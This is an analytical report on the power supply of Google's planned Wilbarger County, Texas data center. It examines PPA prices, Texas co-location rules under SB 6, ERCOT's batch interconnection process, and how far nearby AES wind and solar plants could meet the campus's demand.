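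Berkeley Lab (2025), a US government research laboratory, put the average cost of power from large solar plants in 2024 at $60 per MWh without tax credits and $41 with them. LevelTen estimated in August 2025 that solar PPA prices would have to rise by at least $8 to $17.50 per MWh to make up for losing the credits. Josh Price, research director at the finance company Crux, said that higher PPA prices would probably make up for the lost credits (DiGangi, 2026, *Analysts expect rising PPA prices as clean energy tax credits phase out*).

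That increase will take time, because many projects now on sale still qualify for tax credits. In a November 2025 survey, developers expected more than 75 percent of projects due before 2029 to keep their credits. LevelTen Energy's *LevelTen North American PPA Price Index, Q2 2026* (2026) noted that the supply of eligible projects can only shrink after July 2026. For the Wilbarger plants, the effect depends on whether the price was already final and who bears the loss if a plant misses its deadline. PPAs sometimes let the developer renegotiate the price or cancel when a tax credit disappears.

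### What PPAs cost in Texas

Texas has some of the lowest contract prices in the country. S&P Global assessed long-term contracts with new solar plants at $40.59 per MWh in west Texas and $41.33 in south Texas on 12 March 2026, about two weeks after the Wilbarger announcement. Short-term contracts were cheaper, in the mid-$30s for solar and around $38 for wind.

LevelTen's figure for Texas solar is higher. It was $49 at the end of 2025, the lowest of the five regional markets listed in pv magazine's *Uncertainty looms as U.S. solar PPA prices climb for second straight quarter* (2026). The figure was $81 in the mid-Atlantic and $115 in New England. LevelTen collects developers' asking prices and publishes the 25th percentile, so a quarter of offers are cheaper. The offers are for virtual PPAs, according to Mercom India's *US Solar PPA Prices Jump 4% in Q3*. Asking prices tend to be higher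 than signed contract prices, which may account for some of the gap between LevelTen's and S&P Global's figures.

Solar prices have changed little since then. LevelTen's North American average rose 4.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and fell 4.8 percent in the second. It then rose 4.9 percent to $64.23 in the third (Penrod, 2026, *Solar PPA prices jump 5% in Q3, mainly on new trade tariffs*). If Texas followed the average, its price would have risen from $49 to about $51.

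Wind prices have risen faster. Texas wind offers rose 19 percent during 2025, and the North American average rose 13.8 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. LevelTen Energy blamed tariffs and the US Department of Defense, which had almost stopped issuing the agreements wind farms need to show they won't interfere with military operations. As a result, buyers were paying extra for wind projects that already had all their permits. Four Horizons was already under construction, so AES may have been offering a kind of project that was in short supply.

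Forecasts for later years vary widely. S&P Global's analysts put new solar in west Texas at about $39 per MWh for plants starting in 2027. For 2028 they gave about $52 if a plant produced 15 percent less than expected, but in the same article they forecast normal prices in the $60s for ERCOT. These figures are hard to reconcile because lower output should raise the price per MWh.

The price Google agreed to pay AES could be very different from any of these numbers. TotalEnergies told investors that it earns a premium of around 10 percent when it sells power together with land and grid access, which would add about $4 to a $41 contract. But AES received a separate payment for the site, and a 20-year commitment from a customer like Google is worth a discount. If most of the power comes from Four Horizons, the solar prices are a weak guide to what Google pays.

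## Co-location and the rules for connecting to the Texas grid

The PPAs would work in much the same way if the plants were 300 miles from the data center. But co-location can change the equipment the plants and data center need, the studies ERCOT requires, and when ERCOT may order the data center to stop using power. The extent of these changes depends on what "co-located" means at this site.

### Four ways to pair a plant with a data center

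A data center and the plant that supplies it can have any of four physical relationships:

| Arrangement | Path of the power | What the data center's grid meter measures | If the plant stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant plant under a PPA | Public grid | All of its use | No change, because the grid already supplies everything |
| Nearby plant with its own connection | Public grid, over a short distance | All of its use | No change |
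| Plant and data center sharing one connection | Private equipment on the site | Its use minus the plant's output | The grid supplies the full load through the shared connection |
| Plant and data center with no grid link | Private equipment on the site | Nothing, as there is no grid meter | The site needs backup power or shuts down |

Engineers call a shared connection "behind the meter" because the plant's power reaches the customer without passing the meter where the site joins the grid. Texas law calls it a net metering arrangement. If a data center drawing 850 MW shares a connection with plants producing 600 MW, the meter records a draw of 250 MW. If the plants' output rises to 1,200 MW, the site sends 350 MW to the grid. With separate connections, the data center's meter would record 850 MW in both cases, even if the plants were across the road.

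Power flows on the wider grid are nearly the same whether a data center and a power plant share a grid connection or connect separately. Sharing a connection can reduce the amount of substation equipment needed, and it may lower the customer's transmission charges. It can also make the site subject to stricter rules for emergencies.

### The arrangement in Wilbarger County

AES's chief executive told analysts in November 2025 that the site was connected to the grid as well as to renewables, and AES's plan to provide retail service also implies a grid connection. Both companies said the plants would be close by. The plants would therefore either have their own grid connections or share one with the data center.

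Google's loose definition of co-location could describe either a shared grid connection or separate ones. AES's promise to build shared electrical infrastructure suggests a shared connection, since a plant and a data center with separate connections would have little to share. Google also wrote that the arrangement would reduce the need for new infrastructure and make better use of the existing grid, which is easier to explain if the plant and the data center use the same connection.

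Crescent Solar is in Wilbarger County, as is the data center, but the Four Horizons wind farm is in Baylor County. The wind farm could still share the data center's grid connection, since wind farms can reach distant substations over private lines, and lines of ten or twenty miles are common. AES could also have connected the solar plant and the data center together and given the wind farm its own link. The data center probably shares a connection with at least one of the plants, but neither AES nor Google has confirmed it.

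### Cleanview's argument for an 18-month start

The most detailed public case for a shared connection, and for its advantages, came from a firm that tracks power projects. Cleanview's *Google Is Proving You Don't Need On-Site Gas*, published in the week of the announcement, argued that co-location would let Google open the data center years earlier than an ordinary grid connection would. The argument has four steps:

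1. In December 2025 AES filed a document showing that it planned to connect an 850 MW data center to 600 MW of solar and 945 MW of wind.
2. A recent rule change lets a co-located data center in Texas use a power project's interconnection agreement.
3. AES had spent years securing its connection, so Google could use it and skip a queue of 225 GW.
4. The wind farm is due in August 2027, so Google can be online in 18 months, compared with five years or more by the usual route.

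Amazon and Meta have said they are building gas plants for their data centers because gas is the fastest way to get power. Cleanview took the Google project as proof that wind and solar can be just as fast.

#### The December filing

Cleanview did not reproduce the document or give a docket number. The most likely place for it is PUCT Docket 35077, which holds interconnection agreements between generators and the companies that own the transmission lines. A typical entry is *Oncor Electric Delivery Company's Transmission Contract Filing* (Yamin, 2025), in which Oncor, a Texas transmission company, submitted its agreement with a planned wind project, Goodnight Wind II. If the AES document is in the same docket, a transmission company rather than AES probably filed it.

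New Project Media's *Hanwha Renewables amends ERCOT interconnection agreement of operational solar farm* described a similar document for Oberon Solar, a 180 MW plant in Ector County. Oncor and the developer agreed to amend the plant's interconnection agreement so that the site could also serve a new 110 MW customer. A similar amendment for AES's plants would closely match Cleanview's description.

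The wind figure also matches Four Horizons exactly. The solar figure is 55 MW higher than the 545 MW AES gives for Crescent, perhaps because the design changed or because one figure is the capacity of the panels and the other is what the plant can deliver. These details make it likely that Cleanview read a real document about this site. But that document is the only source for the data center's 850 MW. That figure is presumably the peak the campus may reach once every phase is running, and data centers usually take years to fill.

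#### Whether sharing a connection avoids the queue

Cleanview did not identify the rule change, and most of the recent changes have made co-location harder. Latitude Media described the history in its coverage of another Texas project. A plant and a customer that wanted to share a connection once only had to register with ERCOT, without a study or an approval. ERCOT began requiring a transmission study in 2022, when cryptocurrency miners and early data centers looked set to connect without anyone checking the effects. In 2025 the legislature also required PUCT approval for customers that join existing plants.

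Cleanview may have meant the 2025 law, Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), because it set deadlines for that approval. If so, the argument would be weaker, since the deadlines apply to plants that were already operating, and AES's plants were still planned or under construction.

A generator's agreement also can't double as a customer's because it establishes only that the grid can absorb the plant's output. A data center needs the grid to deliver power to it, including on a calm night when the plants produce almost nothing. Lines that can carry 1,490 MW away from the site on a windy afternoon may not be able to bring 850 MW to it on a hot evening, when customers elsewhere are competing for the same lines, so that case needs a separate study. For existing plants, ERCOT told regulators in September 2025 that it would use its ordinary large-load study to check the effect on transmission (Vegas, Rickerson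 and Seely (2025), in *Update on ERCOT Interim Process for Net Metering Arrangement Study Details*).

The 225 GW backlog is also a poor measure of the wait, because much of it was speculative and a serious project did not have to wait for all of it to connect first.

A simpler explanation for Google's speed is that AES had already waited to connect to the grid, with some of that wait perhaps dating back to the hydrogen project. If so, Google bought a project that had gone through much of the connection process before the queue grew so large. Another company can't get the same advantage just by building next to a wind farm.

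Sharing a connection seems to save time. Texas regulators have described the strict conditions on co-located data centers as a risk that developers can accept in return for faster power, according to Latitude Media. The first project to go through the new approval process applied in late October 2025 and was expected to be online by the end of 2026.

#### How the 18 months compare with the building schedule

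August 2027, 18 months after the February 2026 announcement, is the date for the wind farm, not the data center. It is near the optimistic end of AES's schedule for Four Horizons, which runs to mid-2028.

The state filings for the first two buildings give a completion date of 31 March 2028.

| Starting point | To August 2027 | To 31 March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 filing | 20 months | 27 months |
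| February 2026 announcement | 18 months | 25 months |
| Early 2024, when local talks may have begun | About 3½ years | About 4 years |

Google could start using part of a building before the rest is finished, so some servers might be running in 2027. Cleanview's article suggested that an 850 MW data center would be running that year, which is much less likely. The two buildings are only the first part of the campus.

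The starting point matters even more. Companies that apply for a grid connection count their wait from the application, while the 18 months begin after AES found the land, finished the studies and signed the agreements. Google will probably open the first part of the campus about two years after announcing it. That is fast, but the whole project will have taken at least four years if local talks began in early 2024.

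### What Senate Bill 6 requires

Governor Abbott signed SB 6 in June 2025. An 850 MW campus is well above the law's 75 MW threshold for large loads. Some of the law's rules cover every new large load in the ERCOT region, and a separate section covers those that share a connection with an existing power plant.

#### The review for existing plants

The section on existing plants addresses the concern that a data center could move in beside a plant that already supplies the grid and use its output, leaving everyone else without that supply. The state would have to find a replacement, and the lines that carried the plant's power might be partly unused.

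The section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Co-location of Large Load Customer with Existing Generation Resource*, requires the plant's owner to notify ERCOT before starting a net metering arrangement. After receiving all the information it needs, ERCOT has 120 days to study the effects and send its recommendations to the PUCT. The PUCT then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, deny it or attach conditions. If it misses that deadline, the arrangement counts as approved. The two periods total about six months, although gathering the information can take longer.

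One condition is mandatory. A plant that made "dispatchable" capacity available to the grid before the arrangement must make at least as much available afterward when ERCOT expects an emergency. Dispatchable usually describes a plant whose operator can turn it up on demand, such as a gas plant. The PUCT may also do any of the following:

- require the data center to reduce its use during certain events
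- require the plant to make its capacity available to the grid during certain events
- protect other customers from the cost of transmission equipment left idle by the arrangement

The PUCT must review conditions with no end date at least every five years. The local wires company can object for reasonable cause, but the law bars most others, including rival power companies, from becoming parties to the case.

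The PUCT turned this section into a detailed regulation, rule 25.205, in the spring of 2026. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), the rule made several conditions standard. A co-located data center must be able to cut its use to zero within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without payment. It can't join the programs in which ERCOT or a wires company pays customers to use less. The capacity returned to the grid must come from the plant on the site, not from batteries or generators elsewhere. The plant's owner and the data center may also have to pay if the arrangement causes a transmission asset to carry at least 25 percent less power than expected.

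#### Why the AES plants probably fall outside it

The section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers an "operating facility" that ERCOT had registered as a stand-alone generator as of 1 September 2025. Neither Four Horizons nor Crescent was an operating facility on that date. Four Horizons was still under construction at the end of 2025, and AES described Crescent as planned in March 2026.

Four Horizons was probably not "registered" on that date, since it was about two years from operating, although ERCOT can enter a plant in its computer model of the grid before the plant starts up. ERCOT has published a list of the generators that counted as stand-alone on that date, according to slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025), so any plant's status can be checked.

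The law also exempts a plant whose registration included a co-located large load when the plant was first energized, even if the load started later. AES could have registered the data center with its plants from the beginning, which would fit the "power first" plan.

AES and Google therefore probably don't need the PUCT's approval under this section, and the standard 30-minute condition doesn't automatically apply to the campus. The exemption should last even if Google adds more buildings in the 2030s, because the section as now written doesn't cover a plant registered after September 2025. The legislature could change that.

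The distinction makes sense because a new plant can supply a data center without taking away power the grid already relied on. It also gives companies like Google a reason to pair data centers with new plants.

#### What applies to the campus anyway

The rest of SB 6 still applies to the campus even though it is outside the co-location review. Its peak demand is far above 75 MW, so it needs a large-load study and ERCOT's approval to energize. The Texas Legislature also required large loads to contribute to the interconnecting utility's costs. In March 2026 the PUCT published a draft rule setting connection standards for all new loads of this size. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026) described the rule's financial obligations as substantial and said they were meant to reduce the risk of stranded investment, meaning lines and substations built for customers that never arrive.

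The campus can also lose power in a grid emergency, when SB 6 allows ERCOT to disconnect data centers. How early ERCOT disconnects a data center depends on its category.

Vegas and colleagues illustrated the sequence with 12,000 MW of large loads that can be cut before other customers. Half of that load is co-located with existing plants, and the other half has backup generators that can cover more than 50 percent of its needs. ERCOT orders the reductions in blocks of 2,000 MW, ten minutes apart, because removing too much demand at once would disturb the grid's frequency. Data centers that need 30 minutes to shut down get their instructions before an official emergency begins, and ERCOT expected to call on them more often. Those that can respond in five minutes can wait until the emergency is under way. If these cuts are not enough, ERCOT orders wires companies to start cutting off ordinary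 customers along with the remaining large loads.

Because its power plants are new, the Google campus would not be in the group co-located with existing generation. It would be in the backup group if it has enough on-site generators. Otherwise, ERCOT would cut its power at the same stage as that of ordinary customers. Neither company has described the backup equipment, but most large data centers have diesel generators, so the backup group seems more likely. Google should plan for interruptions either way.

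### The Goodnight wind farm case

The first data center to go through the review for existing plants is also one of Google's projects. Goodnight Wind is a 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County that has been running since 2024. Crusoe, a data center developer working with Google, proposed two data centers that would share its grid connection. Load One would use up to 265 MW and Load Two up to 260 MW, for a total of 525 MW, nearly twice what the wind farm can produce. (Another part of the campus is to have off-grid gas turbines, which the next section discusses.)

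The PUCT approved the arrangement for Load One on 23 April 2026. *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm* (Webb, 2026) reports that commissioners voted 5–0 and that one regulator called the arrangement the "first of its kind" on the state's main grid. The order required the data center to shut down within 30 minutes in an emergency so that the wind farm's full capacity could serve other customers.

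Load Two was more contentious. Crusoe and the wind farm's owner applied on 9 January 2026. In March, Crusoe transferred the data center to a new company, Ensign Infrastructure, apparently to keep its debts and legal risks separate from the rest of Crusoe. ERCOT recommended the same 30-minute condition for Load Two, which would require cutting about 525 MW of load, roughly twice the wind farm's 265.5 MW capacity.

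#### The developers' objections

Crusoe, Ensign and the wind farm's owner made several arguments against the conditions during the rulemaking and the two cases.

They said ERCOT was counting the wind farm twice, because Load One already had to give up as much power as the wind farm's maximum output. In their view, the law let the PUCT make up for generation the grid lost through co-location, but not control every customer at the site.

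Crusoe also said that 30 minutes was too short, because an AI data center needed at least an hour to shut down without risking damage to servers and the loss of calculations in progress. It argued that the law's requirement to keep dispatchable capacity available did not apply to wind farms, which are not dispatchable.

Ensign objected that ERCOT could order the data centers off on a calm day, when the wind farm had no power to send to the grid, without paying them. It called this a "massive, free ancillary service", referring to the reserves that ERCOT normally buys to keep the grid stable. Ensign added that data centers were well suited to paid programs for reducing demand, so banning them would deprive the grid of a useful resource.

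#### The commission's decision

The PUCT approved Load Two in late July 2026 and kept nearly all of ERCOT's conditions. The order's main reason was that both data centers were behind the same meter. If only Load One shut down, Load Two would use the wind farm's power before any of it could reach the grid.

An example shows where the two sides disagreed. Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 MW when an emergency begins.

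| | Data center use | Wind output | At the shared connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both data centers running | 525 MW | 200 MW | Draws 325 MW |
| Only Load One shut down | 260 MW | 200 MW | Draws 60 MW |
| Both shut down | 0 MW | 200 MW | Sends out 200 MW |

The developers could correctly point out that shutting down Load One already improves the grid's position by 265 MW, and the commission that the site is still drawing power while none of the wind farm's output reaches anyone else. The question was whether Load Two should be treated like any other new customer. If it had its own connection a mile away, this condition would not apply, even though the grid would be in almost exactly the same position.

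ERCOT answered that a lenient rule would be easy to exploit. A developer could put a very large data center beside a tiny generator and agree to cut only as much load as the generator produced. The rest of the data center would keep running through the emergency.

The text of SB 6 supports the commission's position. The mandatory condition concerns dispatchable capacity, so Crusoe had a fair point about wind. But the law separately lets the commission require a data center behind the meter to reduce its load, and it doesn't limit the reduction to the size of the plant. The commission also held that the needs of the grid came before the danger to the servers, and that the developers had voluntarily accepted that risk in exchange for a faster connection.

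The developers won one small concession, which is that ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", though the data center still has to be able to shut down in 30. The company can volunteer to respond within 10 minutes. If necessary, a circuit breaker will disconnect the site. The conditions also bind any future owners, and the wind farm and Ensign have to return to the PUCT for a review three to five years after the order. ERCOT found no transmission equipment that the arrangement would leave idle.

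Utility Dive quoted Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, as saying the decision was not a "death blow" to co-location but meant that such sites now essentially needed full backup power. Talley later called this an untested assumption. A better test may come from Amazon and the power company Vistra, which have applied to put a data center beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. A nuclear plant produces steadily and could supply the grid in almost any emergency, so the data center's effect on everyone else would be much easier to measure.

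#### What would carry over to Wilbarger County

The conditions themselves probably would not. They come from the section of SB 6 on existing plants, and AES is building new ones.

The argument about double counting would also be different in Wilbarger County, where the two likely plants have a combined capacity of 1,490 MW, about 1.75 times the campus's 850 MW load. On a windy, sunny afternoon, they could power the whole data center and still send electricity to the grid. At Goodnight, by contrast, the data centers can use almost twice the wind farm's maximum output.

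But capacity is a poor guide to output in an emergency, which may well come on a calm winter evening when the solar plant is producing nothing. The campus would then draw nearly all of its power from the grid, and so would the Goodnight data centers. ERCOT's concern about large loads with too little generation to support them would then apply to both sites, whether the plants are old or new.

The evidence about hardware would also apply, since Google has the same problem in both places if AI servers need an hour to shut down safely. Google has more experience than most companies in moving computing work between data centers, which may make a quick shutdown less disruptive for it. It has not said how the Wilbarger campus would respond.

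The case also shows that the commission considers it fair for data centers to accept interruptions in return for connecting quickly. If the legislature or the PUCT later moves to extend the 30-minute rule to new plants, the developers' objections at Goodnight are unlikely to prevent that change.

### Batch Zero and the August suspension

Large loads not covered by the review for existing plants go through ERCOT's general process, which switched in mid-2026 from studying each load individually to studying loads in batches.

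Suppose three data centers of 300 MW each want to connect to a part of the grid with room for 600 MW. Under the old method, ERCOT could approve the first two and tell the third that it needed a new line. If the first then withdrew, the third would no longer need the line, and its study would be wrong. In a batch, ERCOT studies all three together, allocates the 600 MW, and plans the new line for the remaining demand.

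The PUCT approved the rules for the first group, called Batch Zero, on 18 June 2026. ERCOT had held more than 200 hours of live discussion before settling on the plan, with about 500 people at each workshop, according to the American Public Power Association.

Developers were keen to get into Batch Zero because ERCOT would allocate the grid's existing capacity to it. Webb (2026) reports in *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* that later groups might have to wait years for new lines. The PUCT also reduced developers' nonrefundable fees, which helps serious projects but may make it cheaper for speculative ones to stay in the queue.

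Under the original schedule, ERCOT would tell applicants in August 2026 how it had classified their projects and would finish a transmission plan for the group in fall 2027 (The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026)). A project that entered Batch Zero in the summer of 2026 would therefore wait more than a year for the plan, and any new lines in it would take longer.

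The new process also includes an option that could suit a site with its own plants. In what ERCOT calls a withdrawal-limited private use network, the customer accepts a firm cap on how much power the site may draw from the grid. If the cap were 300 MW and the plants were producing 400 MW, the data center could use 700 MW. If the plants' output fell to 50 MW, the data center would have to cut its use to 350 MW or turn on batteries or generators. Because the grid never has to deliver more than 300 MW, the site should need fewer new lines. White & Case suggested that developers might turn to this option after the Goodnight decision. The option did not exist when AES and Google signed their agreements, and there is no sign that they have adopted it.

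ERCOT was due to start sending out the August classifications on 7 August, but it never did. Governor Abbott had ordered the audit of data centers four days earlier, and ERCOT postponed the classifications until the audit was complete. The audit covers each project's owners, public funding, source of power, water use and plans for dealing with the local community. Projects that don't provide this information could lose access to the grid, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026). In his letter, Abbott complained that some data centers had ignored an earlier PUCT survey about water and power.

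In practice, ERCOT's suspension of approvals burdened any developer with a finished building. White & Case argued that the letter did not change state policy or place new burdens on data centers, because the audit only collects information, and that may be correct as a matter of law. With the audit findings due on 10 December 2026, Batch Zero was already at least four months behind, and the transmission plan could easily slip into 2028.

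Neither company has said where the Wilbarger campus stands in this process. The agreements AES had signed by February 2026 suggest that ERCOT had finished the main studies for at least the first phase. If so, ERCOT should treat the campus as existing demand when it calculates how much capacity is left for Batch Zero. Later phases might have to join a batch if the agreements don't cover the full 850 MW.

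The campus will still need ERCOT's approval to energize, but probably not before 2027. A suspension that ends in early 2027 would do the project little harm. If the suspension lasts longer, or if the state introduces new conditions after the audit, Google could end up with finished buildings and a working wind farm beside them but no permission to switch on the servers.

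## How much of the data center's demand wind and solar can meet

If the plants beside the Wilbarger County data center are Four Horizons and Crescent Solar, they should produce about 60 percent of the electricity the finished campus would use in a year at full power. In a single hour, the share could range from a few percent to well over 100 percent, because the servers will run day and night while the plants' output will vary with the weather.

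### What "powered by clean energy" can mean

Technology companies use phrases like this for three different claims:

- New supply: a developer built clean plants because the company agreed to buy the power.
- Annual matching: over a year, the plants produce at least as much electricity as the data center uses.
- Hourly matching: clean plants on the same grid produce enough in each hour to cover what the data center uses in that hour.

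Annual and hourly matching can give very different results. A hypothetical data center uses 100 MWh every hour, or 2,400 MWh a day. It buys all the output of a solar farm that produces 400 MWh an hour for six hours a day and nothing for the other 18. The farm produces as much each day as the data center uses, so if every day were the same, the data center could claim a 100 percent annual match. But the farm covers the data center's use in only six of 24 hours, so the hourly match is 25 percent. Other plants supply the power for the remaining 18 hours, and in Texas many of those plants burn gas.

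Google wrote that the Wilbarger data center would start up alongside "its own clean power and generation capacity to meet its load". AES is building the plants now, which supports the claim that the supply is new. It is harder to establish whether Google's contract caused AES to build them. AES had planned a similar amount of wind and solar for the hydrogen project, and the federal tax-credit deadlines gave it another reason to start work. But lenders usually want to see a buyer, and Air Products had left the hydrogen project. The deal with Google probably decided whether the plants went ahead, although AES might have found another buyer.

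The words "meet its load" suggest annual or hourly matching, but Google gave no percentage and no period. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google reported that 2025 was the ninth year in a row in which its renewable energy purchases equaled its electricity use (Brandt, 2026). That is a worldwide total, in which a surplus in one country can offset a shortfall in another, so it doesn't show how much of the Wilbarger campus's power will be clean.

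### The annual calculation

A capacity factor of 40 percent is a reasonable assumption for Four Horizons. Texas wind farms produced about 129.5 million MWh in 2025, according to TransAnchor's *Texas Electricity Generation*, a web page that republishes federal data. The state has roughly 42 GW of turbines, so their average capacity factor was about 35 percent. That average includes turbines from the 2000s and reflects output lost when power lines were full, so a new wind farm in a windy county should do better.

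Texas RE, which monitors the reliability of the ERCOT grid, received reports from solar plants totaling 25,821 MW that produced 43.5 million MWh in a year, a capacity factor of 19 percent. But the reporting plants totaled only 15,662 MW the year before, so some of the new plants probably reported for only part of the year. Using the average of the two capacities gives 24 percent, so an assumption of 25 percent for Crescent is slightly generous.

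At a 40 percent capacity factor, 945 MW of wind produces about 3.3 million MWh a year (945 × 8,760 hours × 0.40). At a 25 percent capacity factor, 600 MW of solar produces about 1.3 million MWh. The campus would use about 7.4 million MWh a year if it drew 850 MW constantly. Thomas, in *Google's Data Center Power Strategy in the Era of AI*, traces the 850 MW figure to interconnection agreements in the PUCT's files.

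Data centers rarely run at their peak all year, so the table also shows an average load of 680 MW, 80 percent of the peak. The second column uses the 545 MW that AES gives for Crescent.

| | With 600 MW of solar | With 545 MW of solar |
|---|---|---|
| Wind output per year | 3.3 million MWh | 3.3 million MWh |
| Solar output per year | 1.3 million MWh | 1.2 million MWh |
| Total | 4.6 million MWh | 4.5 million MWh |
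| Share of use at a constant 850 MW | 62% | 61% |
| Share of use at an average of 680 MW | 78% | 76% |

The uncertainty about the solar plant's size has little effect on coverage compared with the wind farm's capacity factor, because wind supplies more than 70 percent of the total. Each five-point change in the wind capacity factor changes coverage at full load by between five and six points. With capacity factors of 35 percent for wind and 21 percent for solar, and the smaller solar plant, coverage at full load falls to 52 percent. With 45 percent for wind, 28 percent for solar and the larger plant, it rises to 70 percent.

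At full load, the gap in the main case is about 2.8 million MWh a year. Google could offset it in annual totals with other Texas contracts. For example, the two TotalEnergies solar farms should produce about 1.87 million MWh a year, or two-thirds of the gap. But Google also needs clean power for its other Texas data centers, and solar farms elsewhere in the state would not supply the Wilbarger campus at night.

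### Testing "almost entirely"

Cleanview wrote that the campus would be "powered almost entirely by co-located renewables". That probably overstates the share of the finished campus's annual electricity use that wind and solar would meet. The two plants together would produce an average of about 528 MW. If "almost entirely" means at least 90 percent, they could meet that share only if the campus used an average of no more than about 587 MW, which is 69 percent of its reported peak.

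The claim could well be true for the first few years. If the first two buildings constantly draw half of the 850 MW, they will use about 3.7 million MWh a year. The wind farm would produce 89 percent of that, and the wind farm and solar plant together would produce 124 percent. These percentages would fall as Google added buildings, unless AES added plants.

Several other unknowns could move the figure:

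- If AES never builds Crescent, Four Horizons would cover about 44 percent of use at full load.
- If Dundee West, the 146 MW wind farm planned for Wilbarger County, is also part of the deal, coverage would rise from 62 to about 69 percent.
- AES may sell some of the output to other customers. Neither company has said that Google is buying all of it.
- Full power lines could force the plants to cut their output on windy days. A large customer next door should reduce this problem, because less of the power has to travel.

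None of these would meet 90 percent of the finished campus's demand if it drew a constant 850 MW. That would take about 2.1 million more MWh a year, which is about what another 590 MW of wind would produce.

### Output hour by hour

Wind and solar in this part of Texas partly complement each other. Solar output peaks at midday and in summer, while inland wind is usually strongest at night and in spring. For planning purposes, ERCOT's *Capacity, Demand and Reserves Report* (2024) credited new solar plants with 76 percent of their capacity during the hours of highest summer demand, and an inland wind farm in Hill County with 22 percent.

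The table uses ERCOT's percentages for the summer afternoon and invented but plausible ones for the other hours. A plus sign means the plants produce more than the campus uses.

| Hour | Wind (945 MW) | Solar (600 MW) | Total output | Campus using 850 MW | Campus using 680 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy spring night | 85%, or 803 MW | 0 | 803 MW | −47 MW | +123 MW |
| Breezy spring midday | 60%, or 567 MW | 80%, or 480 MW | 1,047 MW | +197 MW | +367 MW |
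| Summer afternoon | 22%, or 208 MW | 76%, or 456 MW | 664 MW | −186 MW | −16 MW |
| Still winter evening | 5%, or 47 MW | 0 | 47 MW | −803 MW | −633 MW |

At night the campus depends entirely on the wind farm, which has to run at 90 percent of its capacity to supply 850 MW. The wind farm may therefore fall slightly short of the campus's full load even on a windy spring night. The large surpluses come during the day, when good wind coincides with strong sun.

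Wind output is low on summer afternoons, but solar output in those hours is dependable. IEEFA (2025), a research group that supports the move away from fossil fuels, found that solar supplied an average of 27.7 percent of ERCOT's peak demand in June 2025 and never less than 22 percent. Demand is harder to meet after sunset, when the solar plant produces nothing but air conditioners across Texas are still running. If the wind farm is at 40 percent of capacity by then, the campus is 472 MW short at full load.

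Combining wind and solar doesn't help on a still winter evening, when plants with a total capacity of 1,545 MW deliver 47 MW, about 6 percent of what the campus needs. Calm, cold weather can last for days and cover much of the state, so wind farms elsewhere in Texas may be producing little too. Cleanview's claim that wind and solar together provide "near round-the-clock clean energy" doesn't hold at such times, although the same article says the grid would make up for drops in output.

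Without storage, surplus power in one hour can't cover a shortage in another, so the hourly match has to be lower than the annual one. If the campus draws a constant 850 MW, the difference is probably only a few percentage points, because the plants would rarely produce that much at once. At 680 MW, they would exceed the campus's needs more often, and the difference would be larger. Neither company has published an hourly estimate.

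### How Google covers the shortfalls at its other Texas campuses

Supplying power when wind and solar fall short is called firming. The Wilbarger campus will apparently rely on the grid for firming, at least in ordinary conditions. Google and its partners have chosen other arrangements elsewhere in Texas.

| Campus | Wind, solar and batteries on or near the site | Source of firming or other supply |
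|---|---|---|
| Wilbarger | 945 MW of wind and 545 or 600 MW of solar (probable) | Grid |
| Haskell | 640 MW of solar and 1.3 GWh of batteries | Batteries for some hours, then presumably the grid |
| Meitner | More than 1 GW of wind, solar and batteries combined | On-site gas |
| Goodnight | 265.5 MW of wind | Grid for four buildings, proposed on-site gas plant for two |

#### Haskell

According to Informed Infrastructure's *Google and Intersect Deepen Texas Roots with New Data Center* (2026), a reprinted company press release, the Quantum plant, which Google's subsidiary Intersect built beside one of the Haskell County sites, was due to start operating in June 2026. Google had only recently begun building the data center by then.

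Quantum's panels would produce about 3,840 MWh on an average day at a capacity factor of 25 percent. The batteries can hold 1,300 MWh, about a third of that output. Without losses, a full charge could supply 100 MW for 13 hours, roughly a night, or 650 MW for two hours.

Google hasn't said how much power the Haskell data center will use. Thomas puts the combined load of Wilbarger and an Intersect project at nearly 2 GW, which would leave up to 1,150 MW for the Intersect site. If that site is Haskell, the solar plant would produce about 14 percent of the electricity the data center would use at full power. The batteries would supply some power after sunset, but the data center would still depend heavily on the grid.

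In Wilbarger County, batteries the size of Haskell's (1,300 MWh) would cover the shortfall at full load for only about an hour and a half on the still winter evening in the table. If wind averaged 10 percent and solar 15 percent over three calm, cloudy days, the campus would be short by about 48,000 MWh, or 37 full charges of those batteries, which could not recharge in between.

Google has been investing in storage for longer gaps. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) describes Google's partnership with Energy Dome, a Milan company whose carbon dioxide batteries are meant to discharge for 8 to 24 hours. Thomas also reports a Google contract for iron-air batteries that discharge for 100 hours. The Wilbarger plans show no sign of either technology.

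#### Meitner

Google and Intersect announced the Meitner campus, in Gray and Roberts counties in the Texas Panhandle, on 4 June 2026. They promised that most of the site's power would be clean "starting on Day One" and that on-site gas would meet less than half of its demand.

That promise is more specific than anything Google has said about Wilbarger, but a site could meet it by running on 51 percent clean power or on 95 percent. The companies didn't disclose the size of the gas plant or the data center. The total of "more than a gigawatt" also includes batteries, which don't generate energy, so it can't be used to calculate annual generation.

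By Meitner's standard, the finished Wilbarger campus would count as majority clean in every case above where AES builds both plants. The main difference is that Meitner will get the rest of its power from an on-site gas plant, while the Wilbarger campus will draw on whatever ERCOT's other plants are producing.

#### Goodnight

Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* (2026) describes a gas plant proposed for the Goodnight campus in Armstrong County. Crusoe, the developer, applied in January 2026 for a permit for 20 turbines with a combined capacity of 933 MW. The plant would have no link to the grid and would be the only source of power for two of the campus's six buildings. The other four would use grid power, with diesel generators as backup, and the turbines would also provide backup for one of them.

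Crusoe told regulators that it intended to run the turbines at full load at all times, switching some off when the site needed less power. A plant meant to fill gaps in wind and solar output would instead sit idle on windy days and start up on calm ones. According to the application, the plant would emit up to 4.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. The design does not include carbon capture.

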